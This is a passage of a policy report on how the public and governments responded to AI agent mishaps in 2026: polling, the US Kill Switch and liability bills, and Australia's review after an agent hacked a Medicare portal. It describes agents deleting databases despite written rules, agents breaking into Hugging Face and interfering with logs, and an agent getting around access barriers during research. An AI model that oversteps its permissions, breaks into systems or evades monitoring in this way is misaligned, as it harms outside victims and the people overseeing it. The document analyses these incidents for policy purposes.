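The overcharging costs $20 million in total, far more than any documented mishap, but each victim might mistake their own overcharge for a billing error. The public would be more alarmed if all the overcharges came on one day, or if the agent had cancelled medical appointments instead.

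People could easily take the Hugging Face intrusion as a sign of worse to come, even though it caused little known damage. Hundreds of agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, and their developer found out from the victim.

### Disobedience and the written apology

Some small losses become memorable because the agent disobeyed an order. An employee deleting a database through a typing error would be a routine accident. But when an agent deletes one despite a written rule against it, readers may conclude that such rules don't constrain agents at all, and they can easily imagine the same thing happening to something more important than car bookings. These incidents suggest a loss of control, which is a large part of what Slovic meant by dread.

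Reporters can quote the apology. Crane, Chandler, Antipov and WinBuzzer all put an agent's admission of fault in their headlines. Grigorev had let his agent go ahead with the deletion, so there was no disobedience to report.

The agent's apology is also the least reliable part of the story. People who learn about agents from these apologies will probably overestimate how often agents knowingly defy people, and underestimate how often mishaps happen because someone left an access token with broad permissions in the wrong file.

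### Opinion before and after July

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March. In it, 55% expected AI to harm their daily lives more than it helped, and 34% expected the opposite. In Quinnipiac's September poll of the same name, taken after the Hugging Face intrusion and after GPT-5.6 wiped home folders, the figures were 53% and 34%, which the pollsters described as little changed.

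The big shift had come earlier. In April 2025, only 44% expected AI to do more harm than good. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database between that poll and the one in March 2026, but the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. Concern about jobs is a much more likely cause of the shift than the deletion of one startup's database.

Other surveys support that explanation. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level of 40%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten expected AI to cut US jobs over the next decade. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also link young people's growing concern to jobs.

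Quinnipiac's polls are better evidence against a large change in opinion than against a small one. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September sample was about as large, the margin on the difference between the two is nearly five points. Suppose one adult in ten followed the Hugging Face story closely and a quarter of those became more negative about AI. That would be more than six million people, but it would raise the national figure by only 2.5 points, which the polls could not reliably detect.

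Pollsters also asked several times whether AI was developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure from February, and YouGov (2026) gives one from May. YouGov's next useful poll surveyed 1,559 adult citizens, starting on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced its part in the intrusion. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

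| Dates in 2026 | Source | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| 24–28 September | Labow | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The fall from 71% to 63% probably doesn't mean people changed their minds. YouGov worded the May question slightly differently, and the answers add up to 100%, so people apparently could not answer "not sure". But nothing in these figures suggests a jump after July. The late-July poll was also early, taken before the public knew that about 700 agents had taken part. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously believed it was one or two.

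### A widening gap between the parties

Although the national average was stable, Democrats and Republicans moved apart. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. The figures were 68% and 56% in late July, and 76% and 54% in AP-NORC's September poll, so the gap grew from 5 points to 12 and then to 22. The exact numbers are uncertain because each party's sample is smaller than the national one and the last pair comes from a different pollster. Still, a general rise in alarm would be unlikely to make Republicans less worried.

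Fear of extinction is growing on the left too, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, which may partly explain why fewer Republicans now say it is moving too fast.

Democrats and Republicans disagree less about rules for AI than about pace. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,154 adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August, in which 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. OpenAI made its announcement during the survey, so researchers with the raw data could compare responses from before and after 21 July. The sample was not random, but comparing responses within one survey would at least avoid differences in question wording.

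### Worry in September

Some measures of worry did rise after the summer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. This doesn't necessarily contradict Quinnipiac's result, because people can come to see AI's risks as more serious without expecting more harm in their own daily lives.

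However, people in the AI industry had just issued a series of warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that one poll followed those warnings, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) treats a Politico poll as evidence that the public believed them. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* mentions the same week of warnings but no particular mishap.

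The intrusion may have prompted some of those warnings and so influenced the public indirectly. Polls taken in September can't separate its effect from that of the warnings. The survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) closed on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement. It would be a good baseline, but a repeat in the autumn would still have measured the effect of the warnings as well.

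### What people fear from agents

When Quinnipiac University asked people in September which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. The 33% is notable given how recently agents came into wide use. But neither answer describes an ordinary mishap, such as an agent deleting someone's photographs, which doesn't harm humanity and which no human intended.

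Making people choose between two worries also hides how many have both. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September 2026) reports a poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were against. The poll also found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The standards question is the closest of these to a frontier-developer rule, and it is a fairly good test of support because it includes a drawback. But it doesn't specify who would set the standards, whether they would cover small developers, or what operators should have to do. A respondent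 could also support the standards because of concerns about jobs, deepfakes or extinction.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main fear is that self-driving trucks will take his job. When he discussed control, he mentioned the film "Terminator". He is only one respondent, but his answer suggests that people who want AI kept under human control may be thinking of an old film rather than anything an agent has done.

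### How many people heard about the mishaps?

The Hugging Face story stayed in the news much longer than most mishaps do. On 20 July, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered Hugging Face's account of the attack. By 24 July, executives at other AI companies wanted OpenAI to explain itself, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). Two weeks later, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) said the affair was costing OpenAI millions. METR's report brought another round of coverage at the end of August, and PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) explained agents to a general audience on 2 September.

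News coverage doesn't show how much the public took in, though. Nobody seems to have published a poll on whether people have heard of the Hugging Face intrusion, let alone PocketOS. The story also had to compete for attention with the United States' war with Iran. The YouGov poll that began four days after OpenAI's announcement covered AI, nuclear weapons and spending on the war.

Few people had personal experience to make up for what they missed. Edelman compared polls from June and September in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* and found no detectable increase in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident. For nearly everyone, an agent breaking into a computer was still something that happened to a company they may never have used.

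Background knowledge is also limited. In March, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Quinnipiac found that 50% of people who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. More coverage might therefore raise concern, although people who are already worried may read more about AI.

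Even people who knew the story drew different lessons from it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes social media users who insisted that the agents had done what OpenAI programmed them to do, or had copied hacker stories in their training data. Platformer replied that OpenAI can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. The same event can therefore lead people to support quite different policies. Those who see only a careless company may want a lawsuit, while those who see machines beyond anyone's control may want development to stop.

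### Did the polls have room to move?

On the broadest policy questions, flat polls are weak evidence that mishaps leave the public unmoved, because most people were already worried. With 86% in favour of independent standards and 9% opposed, a mishap that converted a third of the opponents would raise support by three points, about the size of a normal polling error. In March, 74% already thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

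The objection is weaker for the questions that pollsters repeated. In March, 45% of adults did not expect AI to do more harm than good, and in February, 37% did not think it was advancing too quickly. Both groups were large enough for a dramatic event to produce a visible shift. The people easiest to persuade may have moved already, since the share with no opinion about harm and good fell from 18% to 11% between April 2025 and March 2026. But the share who expected more good than harm was 34% in both March and September.

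When most people already agree, strength of feeling is a better measure. In March, 38% of adults were "very concerned" about AI and 42% were "somewhat concerned". If a mishap moved a million people from somewhat to very concerned, the total would still be 80%. When Quinnipiac asked about human survival in September, 38% were also very concerned, but that is a different fear, so we can learn little from comparing the two.

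### Opinion, importance and opportunity

Events can also have political effects without changing anyone's opinion. A voter who supported more AI regulation before an event may give pollsters the same answer afterward, so the poll records no change. But she may now care enough about the issue to raise it with her senator. The senator may also use the event to propose a bill, even if no constituent has mentioned it.

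The November 2026 midterm elections are the best evidence so far of how much agent mishaps matter to voters. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centres. Agent mishaps are missing from that list. Voters see a higher electricity bill every month, whereas a deleted database belongs to someone else. Opposition to data centres was also strong months before the intrusion. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed one in their own community, and most of them mentioned electricity costs.

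AI's prominence did not win many votes either. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the news site Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide races outside some local contests and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly. But the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so any group that had mostly backed Democrats would have done well. In the AP-NORC poll a few weeks before the election, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, so a candidate could not count on gaining votes just by raising the subject.

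There is stronger evidence that mishaps give politicians an opportunity. About ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a Senate subcommittee was discussing rogue agents, and California's attorney general sued in November. Senator Chris Van Hollen was calling for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime" in mid-September, when Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared. None of this required the public to change its mind, because most people already wanted more regulation.

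Pollsters changed their questions too. Quinnipiac's March report covers jobs, trust, health care, military targeting and data centres, but not autonomous agents. The September report opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and includes questions about agents, guardrails and safety standards. Pollsters had evidently started to treat agents as a political subject, whether because of the intrusion or the warnings that followed it.

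Birkland's work suggests that such an opportunity mostly helps groups that already have proposals ready. The event that creates it also influences what the proposals are about. An oil spill led to a law about oil spills, and a break-in by agents is likely to lead to rules about hacking and how developers test dangerous models. Those rules might do little for the startup that lost its booking database, even though ordinary mishaps like that one are probably far more common.

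## What have governments done?

Since July 2026, governments have mostly proposed rules for developers on hacking, testing and incident reporting. California, New York and the EU already had laws requiring frontier developers to report certain incidents, but legislators wrote them with catastrophes in mind. A deleted database or a drained bank account falls far below most of their thresholds.

### What do developers have to report?

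California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

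- Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or something that would be a crime such as theft if a person did it.
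- The developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 counts intangible property as property, which should avoid the argument over whether data qualifies. But this hardly matters for mishaps, because the threshold is $1 billion in a single incident. That is more than 2,260 times the LOBSTAR transfer, which was worth $441,788 on paper.

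New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments passed in 2026 aligned its definitions with California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report. The version legislators first passed in 2025 came closer to covering mishaps. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. PocketOS's agent did something nobody had requested, but Anthropic could have argued that losing a booking database was poor evidence of such a risk.

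The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act gives no figure for "serious".

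A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of harm.

The table applies these rules to the three hypothetical mishaps from the previous section and to the Hugging Face intrusion. It assumes that the model is large enough for each law to apply and, for the EU column, that the harm happens in Europe.

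| Incident | California | New York (from 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's database, later restored | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not, since the loss was temporary |
| An agent drains a pensioner's account | Not reportable | Not reportable | Doubtful, unless the shock seriously harms his health |
| A shopping agent overcharges a million people $20 each | Not reportable, since $20 million is 2% of the threshold | Not reportable, for the same reason | Possibly, as serious harm to property, within 15 days |
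| Agents break into Hugging Face | Only if their interference with logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, within 15 days | Same test, within 72 hours | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, within 5 days |

The developer, not the operator, must make any report due under these rules, although data-protection law might require the operator to report lost personal data. In Europe, the permanent loss of a database of personal data might also count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, so Anthropic could have to report a deletion like PocketOS's if the backups were gone.

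The deadline also starts only once the developer learns of the mishap, and the developer usually cannot see what its model did to a customer's database. Signatories of the EU code have agreed to look for incidents in news reports and on social media, and to give customers a way to report them. Anthropic could have learned about PocketOS from the headlines, but it cannot report a mishap if the operator restores a backup and tells nobody.

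### After Replit and PocketOS

No government appears to have taken formal action over the Replit agent's deletion of Lemkin's database in July 2025 or the deletion of PocketOS's in April 2026. California enacted SB 53 two months after the Replit deletion, but State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill earlier that year, and the law would not have required anyone to report the deletion.

The closest thing to an official response was non-binding guidance for operators of agents, issued by five countries' cyber agencies. The agencies advised organisations to limit what their agents can access, which would have helped PocketOS.

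Governments had reasonable grounds for not intervening in either case. Lemkin and Crane recovered their data, the companies involved changed their products within weeks, and the victims were businesses that had contracts with their suppliers. Officials might have taken more interest if the rental firms' customers had suffered a more serious loss than a car booking.

### Bills that were ready before July

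Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) cites the intrusion as one reason for the bill. The other reason is that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. The department was responding to what the models could do rather than to a mishap.

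However, the intrusion cannot have been the original reason for the bill. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement.

The Act would apply to companies that offer customers an AI system whose training used more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Lieu's office refers to these companies as developers, but the definition also includes a company that runs a system incorporating someone else's model, so a very large application maker could qualify. A covered company would have to:

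- keep the technical ability to stop the model, cut off users, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use;
- report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it;
- obey an emergency order from the department to slow, restrict or shut down the system after such an incident.

Breaking the rules would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to comply in the meantime.

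Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The financial threshold is a tenth of California's, but five times the loss in the overcharging example. A "loss-of-control scenario" is covered even if it causes no harm, and includes a system behaving "contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes context. Lemkin's agent broke an order to change nothing and wiped a live database, so a company covered by the Act would have to report it if a court considered the context high-stakes. PocketOS is a harder case because the agent broke general safety rules while pursuing a goal it had been given.

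The bill may not cover the sponsors' own example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment arguably wasn't controlled, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays within the test.

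A shutdown switch would also do little to stop a single deletion that takes nine seconds. It would be more useful against a repeated error, such as the flaw that made GPT-5.6 wipe home folders, because the developer could move users back to an earlier version of the model. The department could require developers to plan for such a rollback.

Congressman Ted Lieu said in an August interview that hacks by rogue agents had made the "AI Kill Switch" bill more urgent (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He conceded that the bill would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their makers cannot recall them. Four of the six agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment ran on such a model.

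Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, used the intrusion to promote a bill with even less connection to it. He cited the Hugging Face incident when he introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, but he had released a draft on 29 June (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill is about consumers' agents. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), it would give agents access to online platforms, protect users' data and require agents to act with a "duty of loyalty" to the user. It is more relevant to cases like Fowler's eggs than to the intrusion, though an agent that buys the wrong thing by mistake has not obviously breached that duty.

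Under the *Frontier Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill (text dated 22 July 2026), licensed outside assessors would review how very large frontier developers manage risk. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had been promoting federal tests of advanced models since 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September 2026. Their bill would have the Department of Energy assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which, according to Roll Call, include loss of control and a significant erosion of civil liberties or competition.

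None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Murphy, divides responsibility between developers and operators more clearly than any other proposal. Reports differ on whether it has been introduced. On 1 October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators "have introduced" it. Roll Call called it "upcoming" the same day, and LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. The senators may have announced the bill on 29 September but not yet formally introduced it, which would explain most of the difference.

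Hawley presented the bill as making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The fullest account of its terms is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the main US hacking law, the CFAA, in three ways:

1. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
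2. A developer would face the same liability if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
3. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

As 葉 describes it, the test for developers is stricter than the word "reckless" suggests, because "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms. Frontier developers test their models' hacking ability and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. An operator would be liable only if it knew what its agent would do, which would excuse most businesses that give an agent an ordinary task.

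Suppose the conference company's agent finds no rooms on a hotel's website, so it breaks into the booking system and cancels someone else's reservation. The company would probably escape liability under this bill because it didn't know the agent would do that, while the developer would have to defend its safeguards. If the agent used the company's own login to delete the company's database, as PocketOS's agent did, the bill would probably not apply, because nobody had hacked anything.

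The incidents Hawley cited all involved other people's systems. He listed attacks on the US Commerce Department, the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, companies and universities. The victims in his hypothetical examples were a hospital emergency room and a bank's customers.

Another of Hawley's bills, the AI LEAD Act, might do more for the victims of ordinary mishaps. The bill, which he introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and so allow product liability claims. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, Durbin argues for the bill by pointing to children and adults who turn to chatbots for advice, and presents it as part of protecting children online.

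### The White House

President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. His executive order of 2 June 2026, issued before the Hugging Face intrusion, invited developers to let the government measure their models' hacking ability and access the models up to 30 days before release. On 29 September he met AI executives at the White House, where several of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the administration announced an executive order on "super intelligence".

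Trump called the commitment "morally binding", meaning it is not legally binding. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists "layers of controls and audits" to adopt. It covers developers, not the businesses that use their models. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, said the next day that Congress could not rely only on voluntary commitments.

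The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, used tougher language on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and its models' other unintended actions. It said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy "any and all harm". Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes the threatened consequences as unspecified. A task force's statement cannot by itself create a legal duty, but companies that want government contracts may comply anyway.

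Read literally, the demand would cover the PocketOS deletion, because that was a harmful incident involving Anthropic's model. It would also cover every other deleted folder and mistaken purchase. No developer could comply, because developers never hear about most of these incidents. The White House presumably meant something narrower.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, shares Bessent's view that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. One advantage of relying on liability is that nobody has to decide in advance which models or incidents matter.

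But relying on liability works only if victims can win in court. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Victims who lose business data have little chance of winning against a developer under American law. An administration that relied on liability for ordinary mishaps would therefore have to change liability law, for instance along the lines of the AI LEAD Act.

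### The Medicare breach

Australia has gone further than the United States, in response to one incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. All dates are Australian:

- 19 June: an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.
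- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 in the morning. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later.
- 15 September: the agency confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

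The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

According to OpenAI's email, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or deleted anything. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September, he also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

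This incident most resembles an ordinary mishap of all those involving developers' own agents. OpenAI had told the Hugging Face agents to hack something, but it had asked this agent for research, a task that a consultancy could have given a commercial agent. The agent met a barrier and found a way around it, much as PocketOS's agent did.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about OpenAI's delay in disclosing the Medicare breach than about the damage. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) quotes his complaint about the wait. OpenAI apologised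 on 29 September and admitted that it should have handled its response better. One of its executives, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, then at least 29 more to report it, and the government took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. A 15-day limit like California's would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent one, but it would not have made the company notice the breach sooner. California's rule itself would not have applied, because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

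### What Australia proposes

The Australian government ordered a review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which made 18 recommendations. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not identify an accident of this kind as important. The review called the incident a "valuable, galvanising opportunity" and concluded that it mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects.

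On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it would enforce standards for every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, with fines that the government has yet to set. Under the proposals, companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use;
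- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough skilled people to do them.

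The review also recommends considering a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Hacking prosecutions are difficult because they require proof of intent, but under this offence prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew what the agent was doing. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia introduced a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024.

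Unlike most of the American proposals, this offence could cover ordinary mishaps. Anthropic developed the model that deleted PocketOS's database. If a similar deletion in Australia counted as harmful conduct, prosecutors could ask whether Anthropic had taken reasonable steps, regardless of how the operator had handled its token. Much would depend on how parliament defined harm.

The reporting duty has the same uncertainty. The review suggests mandatory, time-limited reports of AI safety matters, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour". Without a minimum level of harm, companies could have to file a great many reports. OpenAI's monitoring flagged severe behaviour in 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's replayed coding tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents did a million such tasks a day would have to file about 630 reports daily, and officials would struggle to find the next Medicare breach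 among them. The review also recommends looking at legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, which should make them less reluctant to report.

None of this is binding yet. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out that the reporting and criminal-law recommendations only ask the government to "consider" changes. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, and it is not clear that the company broke any Australian law. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the new laws would have covered the breach.

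### Which incidents did the work?

| Response | Whom it targets | Does it bind? | Incident its backers cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers and perhaps the largest application makers | No, it is a bill | Hugging Face, and the hacking ability of two Anthropic models |
| AI AGENT Act | Suppliers of consumers' agents, and online platforms | No, it is a bill | Hugging Face |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, with separate tests | No, and reports conflict on whether it has been introduced | Break-ins at government, company and university sites |
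| White House commitment | Developers | No | The reports of the signing mention none |
| Super Intelligence Force's warning | Developers | Doubtful, since the consequences are unspecified | Anthropic's unintended actions |
| Australia's standards and regulator | Developers | Not until parliament legislates | The Medicare breach |

Of the agent incidents, backers of these measures relied almost entirely on those involving developers' own agents. None seems to have relied on Replit, PocketOS or any other deletion at a customer's business, though some of those cases had been in the news for months.

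However, politicians have sometimes cited incidents in support of measures they were already planning. The Kill Switch Act and the AI AGENT Act existed in draft before OpenAI's announcement, and Australia was already heading towards AI legislation. Information Age describes the breach as giving the government "more fuel", and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) refers to new laws from 2027. In these cases the incidents mostly gave politicians a reason to act faster. Australia's plans for incident reporting and a new criminal offence are the measures most likely to have been caused by an incident, because they came out of a review that the government ordered after the breach.

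It probably mattered that the victims included governments. Albanese could speak for the owner of the Medicare portal, whereas Crane had to publish his own account and hope people read it. The politics were also simpler because OpenAI had run the agent itself. Albanese had only one company to call, and they didn't have to argue about what permissions someone else had given the agent. If a consultancy's agent had broken into the same portal, ministers would first have asked what the consultancy had been doing.

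The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list also harmed an outsider during a routine task, but an ordinary user was running it. Australia's cyber agency drew attention to the news report about the incident.

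## Do mishaps justify duties on developers?

Politicians have mostly cited break-ins by developers' own agents, but ordinary mishaps could also justify putting duties on developers. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Mishaps cause losses that developers do not bear.
2. Developers can prevent some of these losses more cheaply than operators can.
3. Contracts and lawsuits will not make developers prevent them.
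4. A rule on developers would, and would cost less than the losses it prevented.

All four have to be true of the same mishaps. For example, a developer might be able to prevent a loss cheaply but already have good commercial reasons to do so.

### Who bears the loss?

A company that does not pay for the harm it causes will usually spend too little on preventing it. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and pollution is the standard example. Weil considers this kind of harm the core policy problem of frontier AI, because developers create risks that other people bear. His example is a model that helps terrorists build a bioweapon, but the same reasoning applies to a model that deletes a stranger's booking.

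It applies less clearly to operators, who choose to use an agent because they expect to gain from it. Herbosch argues that if operators knew the risks, they would favour more reliable agents, and developers would have to improve their products to keep their customers. The law would then only need to make developers supply accurate information. On this view, the deletion of Grigorev's platform was an ordinary business loss that he could weigh against the time the agent saved him.

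Herbosch doubts that operators can know enough for this to work, because developers cannot fully inform customers about models whose behavior they cannot fully predict. He therefore wants liability to encourage better performance as well, especially for complex systems. Customers now lack the information they need, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's published results are not comparable. But that is a better reason to require comparable tests than to tell developers how to train their models.

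The first premise is much more convincing for outsiders. The stranger who lost her hotel room did not choose the agent and could not have protected herself from it. Herbosch would give such victims a claim against both the developer and the operator. But there is less evidence about outsiders than about other victims, and the documented harm to them from customers' agents is mild so far, mostly missing car bookings and a day without coursework.

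### The cheapest cost avoider

The second premise relies on an idea from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply should sometimes pay to prevent it, as the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* explains. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider.

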